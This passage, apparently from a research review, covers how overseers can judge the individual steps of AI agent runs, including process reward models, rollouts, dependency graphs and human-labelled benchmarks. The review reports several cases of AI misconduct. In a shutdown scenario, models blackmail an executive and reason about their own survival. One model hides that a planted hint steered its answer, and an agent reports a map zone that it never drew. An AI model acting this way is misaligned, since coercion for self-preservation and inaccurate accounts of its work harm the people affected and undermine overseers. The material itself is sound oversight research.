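After reading the file, the agent could reasonably have run the tests, looked up where `end` comes from, or asked the user which time zone the report uses. ProofWriter can list every proof because its rules define what counts as one, but nobody can list every acceptable way to fix a bug. A checker that compares the agent's steps with a reference solution will therefore mark some good steps wrong.

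Error labels have the same problem. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that when a task has several valid trajectories, there can be several valid answers to which step of a failed run went wrong. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a step decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. Several steps can meet this definition, and by convention the earliest one becomes the label. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead looks for the point where the state first went wrong in a way that led to the failure, and notes that this may not be the decisive step.

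Suppose the agent in the example had given up after the failed test. The run would have succeeded if the agent had either guessed better at step 2 or kept going after the test. A model could therefore reasonably pick the decision to give up as the error, but a benchmark that accepts only the earliest decisive step would mark that answer wrong.

Mistakes also matter less when the agent can recover from them. Xi and colleagues describe a web agent that clicks the wrong button and then uses the back button to return. In another of their examples, an agent must leave the target page to log in before it can post a comment there.

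First-error labels don't fit such cases because they treat errors as final. Under the rule in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, everything in the bug fix from step 2 onwards is wrong, including the complete run, even though its result is correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains that in ProcessBench, a model that finds no error marks the whole solution correct. Answering "step 2" would therefore classify a successful fix as faulty.

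Models that rethink their work cause this problem in mathematics too, and researchers have handled it in opposite ways. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) separates steps that build on a flawed premise from the points where the model corrects itself and the error stops spreading. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives no credit for recovery, so a rollout that reaches the right answer by explicitly revising an earlier step counts as a failure for that step. This makes sense for deciding whether a line of algebra is true, but it would penalise an agent for running quick experiments, which are often the best way to learn how a system behaves.

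People who label agent runs therefore need rules for exploration. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a neutral label for reasonable steps that achieve little. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) allows agents to search with several different keywords, but counts it as a fault if they repeat a query they have already seen fail. This rule is sensible, but somebody still has to decide when two differently worded queries are equivalent.

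### Value that appears later

Reading a file is useful only if the agent goes on to use what it read. Fan and colleagues found that models had particular trouble marking neutral steps. They suggest this is because the value of such a step often becomes clear only from its later effects. A PRM that scores steps as they appear doesn't have that information.

Giving a judge the whole trajectory lets it take a step's consequences into account, but creates a different problem, because the judge also mixes up those consequences with the effects of later decisions. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, asked a language model which step to blame in each of 70 runs. They kept the model and its instructions the same and varied only whether it could see the steps after the one it was judging. When it could, it blamed a later step in 59 runs and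 the same step in 10. The average shift was about half the length of the trajectory.

Rollouts should avoid both problems, because they measure how much a step changes the chance of success. He and colleagues tried this under favourable conditions. The agent only had to find the files a bug fix would need to change, the researchers knew the right files, and all 100 actions they re-executed as a check gave the same result every time. They ran 1,901 continuations from 190 points in 38 tasks. About 5% of the estimated step effects were statistically significant, which is what chance alone would produce, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

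The steps may still have had an effect, since eight continuations from each point is a small sample, and at about half the points the outcome never varied. But eight is a typical number for labelling mathematics steps. In this experiment, variation in the outcomes depended mostly on which task the agent had, and hardly at all on how far along it was or which tool it used. To find out which step mattered in a particular run, an overseer would have needed far more continuations, perhaps more than is feasible.

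### Premises and goals that nobody stated

FoVer could hand a step to the Z3 solver because the problem contained all the premises. In the bug fix, the crucial fact was the value of `end`, which came from a failed test. A list of premises that included that output would need constant revision, because an edit can make what the agent read earlier false. After step 3, for instance, the line that the agent read in step 1 is no longer in the file. *StateTape* (2026) tackles this problem by matching each change to the code against the agent's stored information.

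Zhao describes an agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes between the first step and the last, the agent has done every step in the right order but confirmed based on an outdated price. A solver given the old price as a premise would not detect the error.

A step can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's reasoning, such as a network timeout. When a setup step fails this way, annotators following the guidelines in *CodeTracer* (2026) mark it as incorrect only if the agent could have avoided the problem. The log isn't enough to judge that, so they have to enter the execution environment.

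The goal may be just as incomplete as the premises. The user who complained about the sales report didn't say whose time zone decides when a month ends, or whether the agent should correct reports that customers already have. Passing the tests doesn't answer either question. Fan and colleagues list ambiguous intent and policy constraints among the differences between tool use and mathematics. In one of their examples, the agent's mistake is accepting a user's claim without using a tool to check it, even though its next step could follow logically from that claim. Outcome rewards and rollout estimates have the same weakness here, because both need a test of success and neither can fix a test that leaves out part of what the user wanted.

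### Actions that nobody can take back

Restarting a rollout in mathematics only requires copying some text. For agents, *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the context, which can always be rolled back by cutting the text short, from the state of the world, which can be only partly rolled back. If the agent had emailed a "corrected" report to customers after step 3, cutting the trace would remove its record of the email but leave the email in their inboxes.

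*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider must have seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the last requirement if anyone has read it.

Restoring ordinary files can also cause problems. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased changes that someone else had made since. Merging the versions kept later changes made in a different paragraph but could not resolve overlapping edits.

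It isn't always obvious which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi's draft register of 536 tools puts 115 in the most severe class, which includes sending content to outsiders. AI systems helped draft these labels. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help, he chose the same class for 75 and a more severe one for 67.

Sandboxes, which are isolated copies of a computing environment, solve only part of the problem. *BunshinRL* (2026) notes that copying an agent's files misses the state of running programs, and that repeating its earlier calls may give different results because of timing or remote responses. Restoring the sandbox also can't undo anything the agent did outside it.

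### Where one step ends

Steps in ordinary reasoning aren't marked by new formulas, and *TRACES* (2026) found no agreement in the literature about what to use instead. Researchers divide the text by sentence or paragraph, train or prompt a model to insert special markers, or ask another model to split the text afterwards. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority split at blank lines, which can fall in the middle of a piece of code or an algebraic derivation.

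*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) tested this convention of splitting reasoning at blank lines, using 200 blank lines from each of two datasets. Three language models voted on whether the reasoning moved on to something new at each point. It did at 33.5% of the blank lines in one dataset and 28.0% in the other, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% of the comparison points within paragraphs. Splitting at blank lines therefore produces pieces that mostly stay on one thought, but about seven in ten of the splits interrupt a thought.

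Agents add actions and results to the reasoning, so the share of faulty steps depends on what counts as a step. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) counts each thought, action and result separately, whereas the earlier work it builds on counts the three together as one iteration. The invented bug fix has five steps as listed, and two of them, the guess and the first edit, are faulty (40%). Those two belong to the same iteration, so counting by iteration gives one faulty step in four (25%). If the agent writes a thought before every action and each thought, action and result is counted separately, the same run has twelve steps, two of them faulty (17%).

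How a trajectory is divided into steps also affects its score. If a PRM gives every step 0.95 and the step scores are multiplied, as Lightman and colleagues did, the same bug fix scores 0.81 as four iterations and 0.54 as twelve events. Rollout estimates also depend on the division. Rollouts that start just after the guess let the agent reconsider before it edits anything, while rollouts that start after the edit measure its chances with a changed file. Step accuracies from two studies aren't comparable unless both divide trajectories in the same way.

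### What code and explicit workflows keep

Some agent settings keep much of this structure. In a typed programming language, a type checker can reject some bad edits before the program runs. Tests give a usable, if incomplete, definition of success, and developers can restore a repository from a saved version.

In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used these properties to train a coding agent. They returned to up to four decisions in each run, had the agent try a different action and finish the task, and compared the test results. Their model solved 41.7% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, while a model trained only on outcomes, for the same time and on the same hardware, solved 36.7%.

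That is good evidence that rollouts can work for agents under certain conditions. The researchers trained only on 3,472 tasks that had given consistent results over three reruns. In a smaller experiment, the advantage shrank when saving and restoring took twice the resources, and disappeared when they took four times as much. The result is also compatible with He and colleagues' failure to find step effects, because training can average many noisy comparisons, while an overseer investigating a single run can't.

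Code also preserves some of the dependency structure. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Where It Matters*, recorded which files each terminal command read and wrote, then worked backwards from what the final tests inspected. The median share of commands on a path to the tests was 57% across 51 successful reference solutions, but 18% across the 18 solutions with at least five commands.

Some of the remaining commands were probably unnecessary, but the method can also miss useful ones. It identifies which file a command read, but not which lines mattered. It links printed output to a later command only when that command repeats something recognisable, such as a file path or port number. In the bug fix, the test run was useful because it revealed that `end` was a day early, and the agent could act on that without copying anything from the output. More generally, He and colleagues argue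 that tracing the flow of data can both include steps that didn't cause an outcome and miss steps that did.

A conversation can resume exactly where it stopped if every participant is simulated, but not if the customer is real. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) makes resuming possible by saving the dialogue, the agent's memory, the simulated user's state and the tool database.

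Workflows written as explicit programs preserve the most structure, because the program marks where each step begins and names its inputs. Some dependencies still go unrecorded. In MetaGPT, a framework Zhao mentions, each agent has a role and subscribes to certain kinds of document. The subscription determines which kinds of document an agent reads, but doesn't record which revision it used.

Xi and colleagues tested their process reward model in a simulated shop, a grid world and a crafting game. They assume that each action has a predictable effect and that the environment scores the result. Their tests are therefore relevant to scoring actions that aren't simply right or wrong, but not to work with unclear goals or irreversible effects.

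## Can the missing dependency structure be reconstructed from a trace?

When nobody supplies the dependency structure, an overseer can try to recover it from the trace. The overseer can read the text to work out which earlier statements support each step. They can also remove or change a sentence and see whether the model reaches a different result, which tests whether that sentence influenced the model. In the bug fix described earlier, the wrong guess may have led to the correct fix without supporting it, so the two methods could produce different graphs of the same trajectory.

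### Reading the links off the text

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, had language models find the premises of each step in mathematical solutions. They define a step's premises as a minimal set of earlier steps that lets a checker verify it, meaning the check fails if any one of them is missing. A model reads the question, the solution so far and the next step, then lists the earlier steps that the next one uses. Repeating this for every step turns a linear solution into a graph.

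The table shows, in percent, the precision of the recovered links (the share of listed premises that were correct) and their recall (the share of correct premises that the model listed). Recall matters more because a missing premise can make a sound step look unsupported, while an extra premise mostly adds clutter.

| Model | GSM8K precision | GSM8K recall | MATH precision | MATH recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
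| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.4 | 63.5 | 55.9 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.6 | 89.3 | 51.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 84.1 | 95.4 | 72.6 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.3 | 97.6 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.9 | 94.4 | 69.4 | 89.8 |

The larger models found nearly all the premises, but on MATH roughly three in ten of the links they drew were wrong. Asking about one pair of steps at a time lowered precision, because the models also marked premises of premises. The reference links came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. The researchers checked 71 of its premise annotations and disagreed with four.

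Mukherjee and colleagues then used the links to look for errors. A model checked each step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against only that step's premises. Next, a program went through the graph and marked any sound step that depends on a faulty one as an "accumulation error". This label is a neat answer to the disagreement between FoVer and *LeanPRM* over how to label such steps.

On GSM8K, the accuracy of the step labels rose from 71.4% to 81.9% for Llama 70B and from 68.5% to 79.8% for GPT-4o. The largest gain was on accumulation errors. Llama 70B identified 12% of these errors in naturally wrong GSM8K solutions when it read the whole solution, and 58% when it used the graph. The method also produced more false alarms, and Llama 70B's accuracy on correct MATH solutions fell from 96% to 78%.

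These solutions were short and came from a small model. Newer reasoning models write hundreds of steps, with doubts, checks and reversals, and the label "premise" doesn't describe how a doubt relates to the calculation it questions. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 14 kinds of link, including inferring, verifying, backtracking and contradicting. Two people annotated each of 31 traces from mathematics, physics and chemistry. Their agreement on the links was 0.92 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. That is impressive, though the annotators had devised the scheme and one of them had already divided the traces into steps.

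Models did much less well. The best one scored 0.65 on F1, which combines precision and recall, and its score also depended on naming the right kind of link. When the researchers corrected 30 automatically drawn graphs instead of drawing their own, the automatic links scored 0.87 against the corrected versions. The traces differed, but I expect part of the gap comes from the editing, since people editing a finished graph tend to leave doubtful links in place.

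ReasoningFlow's main result for an overseer is that 79.6% of faulty steps in the reasoning models' traces had no path to the final answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. This would explain why a checker that finds real errors can still be poor at picking solutions. But a model drew the dependency graphs, and any link it missed could have cut a path from an error to the answer, so the true share of harmless errors may well be lower.

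### Finding the links by experiment

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure how much each sentence changes where the model ends up. To test a sentence $S_i$, they cut the trace just before it and sample 100 continuations, in each of which the model writes some replacement $T_i$ and carries on to an answer. They also sample 100 continuations from just after the original sentence. A replacement that means the same as the original is uninformative, so they keep only those whose similarity in meaning, according to a separate language model, is below the median. The importance of the sentence is then

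$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A'$ is the answer without the sentence, $A$ is the answer with it, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose that with the sentence, the model answers 19 in 80% of continuations and 20 in the rest, and that without it, the model gives each answer half the time. The sentence's importance is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

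One of their examples asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first heads towards 20, because each of the five digits takes four bits, but the leading zero in the binary form doesn't count, so the answer is 19. In sentence 13 the model decides to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that end correctly jumps. An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, misses this sentence's effect because the model hasn't done the conversion yet. More generally, sentences that planned or reconsidered had more effect on the answer than sentences that calculated. In this example, the calculating sentences matter less because most continuations will do the arithmetic once the model has decided to convert the number.

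The same samples can link pairs of sentences. The strength of a link is the chance that the later sentence, or one close to it, appears when the earlier sentence is present, minus the chance that it appears when the model has replaced the earlier sentence. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the chance of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39.

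This takes a lot of sampling. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations per sentence comes to about 14,400 for one trace and 288,000 for the 20 traces in the study. The researchers chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. If a model nearly always gives the same answer, no single sentence will appear to matter.

### Removing a thought that comes back

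A model may simply restate a deleted idea two sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by resampling repeatedly and counting how many attempts it takes before the idea stays away, which they call its resilience. They then compute importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appears at any later position:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid \forall j \ge i:\ T_j \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

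They applied this to a simulated office in which an AI email assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. They took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open models and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" were the easiest to remove and had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had higher importance. The simpler formula had given all types of sentence roughly equal importance.

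The planning result is partly circular, because a continuation that never again mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in a threat, whatever the deleted sentence did. The survival result is harder to dismiss, because the models kept blackmailing at nearly the same rate even in continuations selected for never mentioning survival. As Macar and colleagues acknowledge, something like self-preservation could still operate inside the model without appearing in the text.

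They also compared ways of inserting a sentence, such as an expression of doubt. Handwritten insertions barely changed the blackmail rate, while sentences the model had produced at that point could change it greatly, in some cases eliminating blackmail. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no immediate effect on the reasoning in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for the model's own sentences. On MATH problems the order was reversed, at 9.2% for handwritten sentences and 32.3% for the model's own. An overseer who chose an editing method by its immediate effect on mathematics would therefore have chosen handwritten insertion, the worse method for the blackmail scenario.

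The scenario is about an agent, but it lacks most of what makes agent work hard to analyse. The model receives all the emails in one prompt and replies once, so its actions never affect its later inputs.

### Support without influence, and the reverse

A statement can influence a model without supporting anything in the trace. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favours answer B, and collected traces that adopted the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model each question without the hint, followed by the opening sentences of the trace, and let it continue. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had apparently biased many small choices, including whether to reconsider, since "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.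 A dependency graph drawn from the text of such a trace would show no link from the hint.

A step can also look connected to the answer but have little causal effect on it. When a model screened résumés, 99% of traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection, and any reader would link that sentence to the decision. Its causal effect was minuscule because the model had already settled on rejection. Similarly, if a trace contains two independent proofs of the same result, deleting either may change nothing, although both support the answer.

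Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of structure on competition mathematics. They measured influence with another method from *Thought Anchors*, which hides one sentence from the model's attention (the mechanism it uses to draw on earlier text) and measures how its predictions for later sentences change. These influence scores predicted the links in the text no better than a rule that joins each step to its nearest predecessors.

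That is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it may seem, because hiding a sentence puts the model in a situation it never encountered in training, and the automatically drawn links contain errors too. The measures of influence also agree poorly with each other. Bogdan and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20 between attention hiding and resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because hiding a sentence measures its direct effect, while resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences.

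The structure an overseer needs depends on the question. An overseer deciding whether a bug fix is justified needs to know what supports the fix. One predicting whether the agent would make the same choice again, or checking whether it acted on a hidden hint, needs to know what influenced the agent's choice.

### Settling for less than a graph

In *Playing Psychic*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) recover a simpler structure and test whether it predicts success. They convert traces from short coding tasks into "thought-trees", using a language model to attach each piece of reasoning to one earlier piece that it continues, contrasts with or rephrases. A simple classifier then uses the tree's shape, the trace's length and wording, and the types of reasoning in the trace to predict whether the final program or answer is right. A tree can't fully represent even the toy deduction, because B rests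 on two premises and each piece in a tree has only one parent.

The classifier's accuracy reached 89%, but always guessing the more common outcome would sometimes have been more accurate. On the simplest tasks that ask for a function's output, the classifier was right about 88% of DeepSeek-R1's traces, but R1 solved 94% of the tasks, so always predicting success would have done better. When another model, QwQ-32B, had to fill in missing code in chains of three programs, the classifier scored 71%, while always predicting failure would have scored about 91%. Across these two kinds of task, guessing the more common outcome would have been more accurate in about half of the twelve combinations of model, task and difficulty. The classifier was clearly better than guessing on single programs with missing code, where it scored 79% and QwQ succeeded about half the time.

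Fang and colleagues also had the models retry traces with unusual features, and R1 corrected 16 of 20 wrong answers on the simplest output-prediction tasks. But the retries included only traces already known to be wrong. An overseer without the answers would also have sent back some correct work.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* keeps a single running estimate of whether the reasoning currently contains an unresolved error. At each step, a trained model predicts a break probability $\alpha_t$, that the step spoils sound reasoning, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, that it fixes unsound reasoning. If $g_t$ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t, starting at 1, then

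$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

In the bug fix, a break probability of 0.8 at the wrong guess would lower the estimate to 0.2. If the estimate stayed there until the final edit, a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9 at that edit would raise it to 0.91.

The formula also makes it possible to train the estimates for earlier steps on cheap outcome labels, since the final value depends on all of them. In mathematics, setting the repair probability to zero reduced accuracy from 72.2% to 68.9% when the PRM guided a search over partial solutions. It had a smaller effect on locating errors, where the ProcessBench score fell from 65.8 to 64.5. The method handles recovery, which agents need, but it links each step only to the next one. If a trajectory contains two mistakes and the agent fixes one, you can't tell from the estimate which remains.

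### The graph inside the model

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) look for errors in the computation that produces a reasoning step. They replace parts of Llama 3.1 8B with components that closely approximate them using features a person can often interpret. For each step, they then build a graph of which input words and features contributed to the model's output. A classifier uses statistics of that graph to predict whether the step is correct.

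On synthetic arithmetic, the method reached an AUROC of 92.5, compared with 76.5 for the best alternative tested. On GSM8K, the figures were 70.2 and 62.6. To catch 95% of the faulty GSM8K steps, it would have had to flag about 80% of the correct ones. A classifier trained on synthetic arithmetic scored only 57.0 on GSM8K, below the best alternative, which needed no training. The method therefore loses most of its signal even when moving from bare arithmetic to word problems, unless the training data include the new task.

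These graphs describe how the model produced one step, so they don't show which earlier steps in a trajectory that step depended on. They do let researchers test directly what caused an error. When evaluating (7*((5+9)+7)), the model multiplied by 7 too early. Zhao and colleagues switched off an active feature associated with multiplication, and the model then added first and got the right answer. The researchers think the method takes too much computation for routine checking and present it as a research tool.

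### Testing a graph with no answer key

The most obvious way to test a recovered graph is to check whether human readers agree on it. This works reasonably well for a graph of support, but it can't validate a graph of influence, because readers may agree about a justification that the model wrote after it had already reached its conclusion.

Another test is whether the graph helps with some other task, such as finding errors, but this test is blunt. When Mukherjee and colleagues had Llama 70B detect errors on GSM8K, its accuracy was 81.9% with the premises it had found itself and 81.5% with the reference premises. Its own links were clearly good enough for this task, but the score would not have shown which of them were wrong.

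Their results also suggest that testing a graph with planted faults may overstate how well it helps find natural ones. Using premises it had identified itself, GPT-4o labelled 87% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with planted errors, but only 65% in solutions with natural errors.

A graph of influence should predict what happens when someone changes a step, so researchers can test it on changes they didn't use to build it. If the graph has no path from a sentence to the final action, replacing that sentence should leave the distribution of actions about the same. Researchers can check a graph of support on synthetic problems such as iGSM, where the true links are known, but a method that succeeds there may not work on agent tasks. In agent work, they can at least use the log to rule out some links. If a graph traces a conclusion to the contents of a file the agent couldn't access, that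 link is wrong.

### Resampling when actions have effects

As with rollouts, resampling an agent's trajectory requires restoring the environment before each continuation. Even where the environment can be restored, resampling takes many continuations. The eight per point that He and colleagues used were too few to identify the steps that mattered, while *Thought Anchors* used 100 on problems chosen because their outcomes varied.

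An agent might perform 50 actions of ten seconds each. If the analysis runs 100 continuations from every action, and each continuation lasts 25 further actions on average, analyzing one trajectory would take about 1.25 million seconds, or two weeks, of machine time. Running the continuations in parallel shortens the wait but requires many copies of the environment.

The environment also makes it harder to remove an idea. If someone deletes every mention of `end` from the agent's reasoning in the bug fix, the failed test will print the value of `end` again. Keeping only runs where the idea never returns would then discard most runs where the agent sensibly ran the tests.

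The résumé experiment suggests a design that needs less compute. Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, sampled only one continuation from each sentence, and pooled the results for sentences with similar meanings. On one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. An organisation whose agents perform the same task thousands of times could pool its sandboxed runs this way and learn which kinds of step tend to change the outcome, though not which step changed the outcome of a particular run.

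## How accurately can models judge the steps of a tool-using agent?

Programs can't grade most of an agent's steps, so researchers ask people to label them and then measure how closely language models agree with those labels. In March 2026, Fan and colleagues released AgentProcessBench, a collection of human step labels for tool-using agents. It measures both how well models match human judgments and how much people agree with each other on what a good step is.

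### How people labelled 8,509 steps

Five models of different strengths each attempted the same 200 tasks, producing 1,000 trajectories. The tasks include 50 from each of four benchmarks. HotpotQA and the harder GAIA contain questions that require searching for information. BFCL tests whether an agent can carry out a series of requests with the right function calls, and tau2-Bench simulates long customer-service conversations. A step is one message from the agent, including any tool call.

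Annotators marked a step +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, −1 if it was wrong or harmful, and 0 if it was reasonable but achieved little. For instance, opening a valid web address that turned out to be unavailable earned a 0, while repeating a failed action unchanged usually earned a −1. Without the neutral label, annotators would have to count necessary exploration as either progress or error. Some benchmarks allow only binary labels, including CUAStepBench, which covers 177 computer applications and is used in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026).

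When a step is wrong, annotators also mark −1 every later step that depends on the error, until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated. To apply this error-propagation rule, they must judge for themselves which steps depend on the error. In the invented bug fix, suppose an annotator marks the wrong guess −1. The first edit clearly depends on the guess, so it also gets −1, and the final fix gets +1 for correcting the mistake. The test run is harder to label because it used the edited file but would have been just as sensible without the edit. Two careful annotators could disagree about it, and the finished dataset would contain only the final label, not the dependency judgement behind it.

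Fan and colleagues gave the model judges a similar set of rules, two of which are hard to follow together. A judge should use only the information available when the agent took the step. But a judge may also rate a false statement as neutral if nothing later relies on it, which the judge can check only by reading ahead.

Two experts labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.767. These figures imply that the experts would have agreed on about 53% of steps by chance, because most steps are +1. The experts could consult official solutions and labels suggested by three language models. Each model's labels matched the final ones only 67% to 72% of the time, so the experts were not simply copying them.

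A separate group relabelled 100 of the trajectories without the suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier and introduced little bias. That seems about right, though some of the 89.1% agreement may well come from both experts having read the same suggestions. The 84% is the fairer figure to compare with a model's score, since the model judges didn't see the suggestions either.

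### How the judges did

The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. That is close to the 84% for people working without suggestions, although they labelled only a sample. The best open model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 with reasoning, reached 68.5%.

The published counts imply that roughly 63% of all steps are labelled +1, so a judge that approved everything would score about 63%. Eight of the 11 open models scored below this baseline. On BFCL, where about 77% of steps are correct, only two of the 20 judges clearly beat a judge that approved everything.

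Finding the first error was harder. A judge scores a point if its first −1 falls on the same step as the annotators', or if neither marks any error. Gemini again did best, at 65.8%, though part of that score comes from runs that contained no error. On the longest quarter of the trajectories in each benchmark, the models' step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and their first-error accuracy by 11 to 22 points.

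Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of two judges, Gemini without reasoning and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen with reasoning. Both gave too many +1 labels, Qwen more so than Gemini. For an overseer, this is worse than giving too few, because it lets bad steps through. Both judges did worst on neutral steps, which they often labelled +1. But only about one step in twenty is neutral, so a judge that mislabelled every neutral step would lose only about five points of accuracy. Most of the judges' errors must therefore be on other steps.

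Like the mathematics PRMs, these judges might score steps by whether the outcome looks right. Models that were better at labelling steps were also better at predicting whether the run had succeeded, with a correlation of 0.81. The labels reward this approach, because one early error that the agent never corrects can make most of the steps in a failed run −1. Still, a judge that used only the outcome, marking every step of a successful run +1 and every step of a failed run −1, would score only about 65% on the published counts. The best judges evidently use information from the steps as well.

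### What the step labels are good for

A natural use for step labels is best-of-N selection, which Fan and colleagues tried on GAIA with eight attempts per question. In the simplest version, the judge picks the first attempt it thinks succeeded. In a two-stage version, it uses its step labels to choose among the attempts it thinks succeeded. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. Its last column shows the two-stage version when the judge labels each step separately, without the error-propagation rule.

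| Judge | Outcome only | Outcome, then steps | Same, without propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7 | 43.4 | – |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 35.9 | 50.9 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 56.6 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6 | 58.5 | 52.8 |

Adding the step labels helped all five judges. A majority vote over the eight attempts, which needs no judge, got 49.1%, and only three of the five judges did better. At least one of the eight attempts was right for 77.4% of questions.

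Dropping the propagation rule hurt two of the three judges tested and helped the third. Fan and colleagues suggest that the rule helps only judges that can reliably follow an error through its consequences. This is plausible, because a judge that wrongly marks one step as incorrect would then mark the steps after it as incorrect too. But all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of 1/53, so the test probably had 53 questions. If so, the largest difference, 13.2 points, amounts to seven questions, and the gain for DeepSeek without reasoning amounts to two.

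Comparing agents by their share of correct steps works less well. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 completed the fewest tasks of any agent in the collection but had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it gave up on hard tasks before it could make many mistakes.

Researchers can also use the labels to train a judge. Fan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on 800 of the trajectories, rewarding a model for matching the human labels. Its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3%, which is lower than it would get by approving every step, to 74.6%, which is well above that baseline. This is encouraging for such a small dataset. However, the benchmark has five attempts at every task, so the model will have trained on other attempts at the test tasks unless the researchers kept all five together when they split the data.

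### Mathematics checkers on agent trajectories

Chen and colleagues found that a PRM trained on mathematics could choose among short programs about as well as one trained on code. But when two groups ran mathematics PRMs unchanged on agents' actions in 2026, the PRMs did badly both times.

In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) had a large Qwen3 model answer questions about data files by writing and running code. They sampled up to 16 attempts per question and had each PRM pick one. The table shows the percentage of correct picks on DABStep, a benchmark of data-analysis questions.

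| Selector | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.7 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 31.6 | 31.6 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | 29.6 | 26.9 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | 30.2 | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| DataPRM, 4B (trained on data analysis) | 37.1 | 39.8 | 40.9 |

All three mathematics PRMs did worse than a majority vote. They also did worse with 16 attempts than with four, much as EurusPRM had done worse with larger pools of MATH solutions. ThinkPRM and GenPRM, two general PRMs that write out their reasoning before scoring, reached about 34% with 16 attempts, still below the majority vote.

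Qiu and colleagues trace the problem to two kinds of step. An agent that hasn't yet seen a file may guess a column name, get an error message and correct itself. The PRMs gave such steps low scores even in runs that reached the right answer. They also passed code that ran without errors but did the wrong thing. In one example, an agent reported drawing a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map, but the zone was missing, and a checker would have to look at the image to notice.

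DataPRM, which the same researchers built for this work, addresses both problems. It gives half marks for errors that the agent can correct, and it can run code to inspect the data. A version without access to the data still reached 38.9%, so most of DataPRM's lead over the mathematics PRMs must come from something other than running code, presumably training on this kind of work.

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested PRMs on 984 single decisions. For each decision, the PRM was given the interaction so far and two possible next actions, one labelled correct and one labelled wrong, so guessing would score 50%. Three mathematics PRMs averaged between 50.8% and 52.8%, and a PRM for web browsing averaged 49.2%. One of the mathematics PRMs scored 29.7% on one group of tasks and 69.4% on another, which looks more like a response to some feature of the format than like weak judgement.

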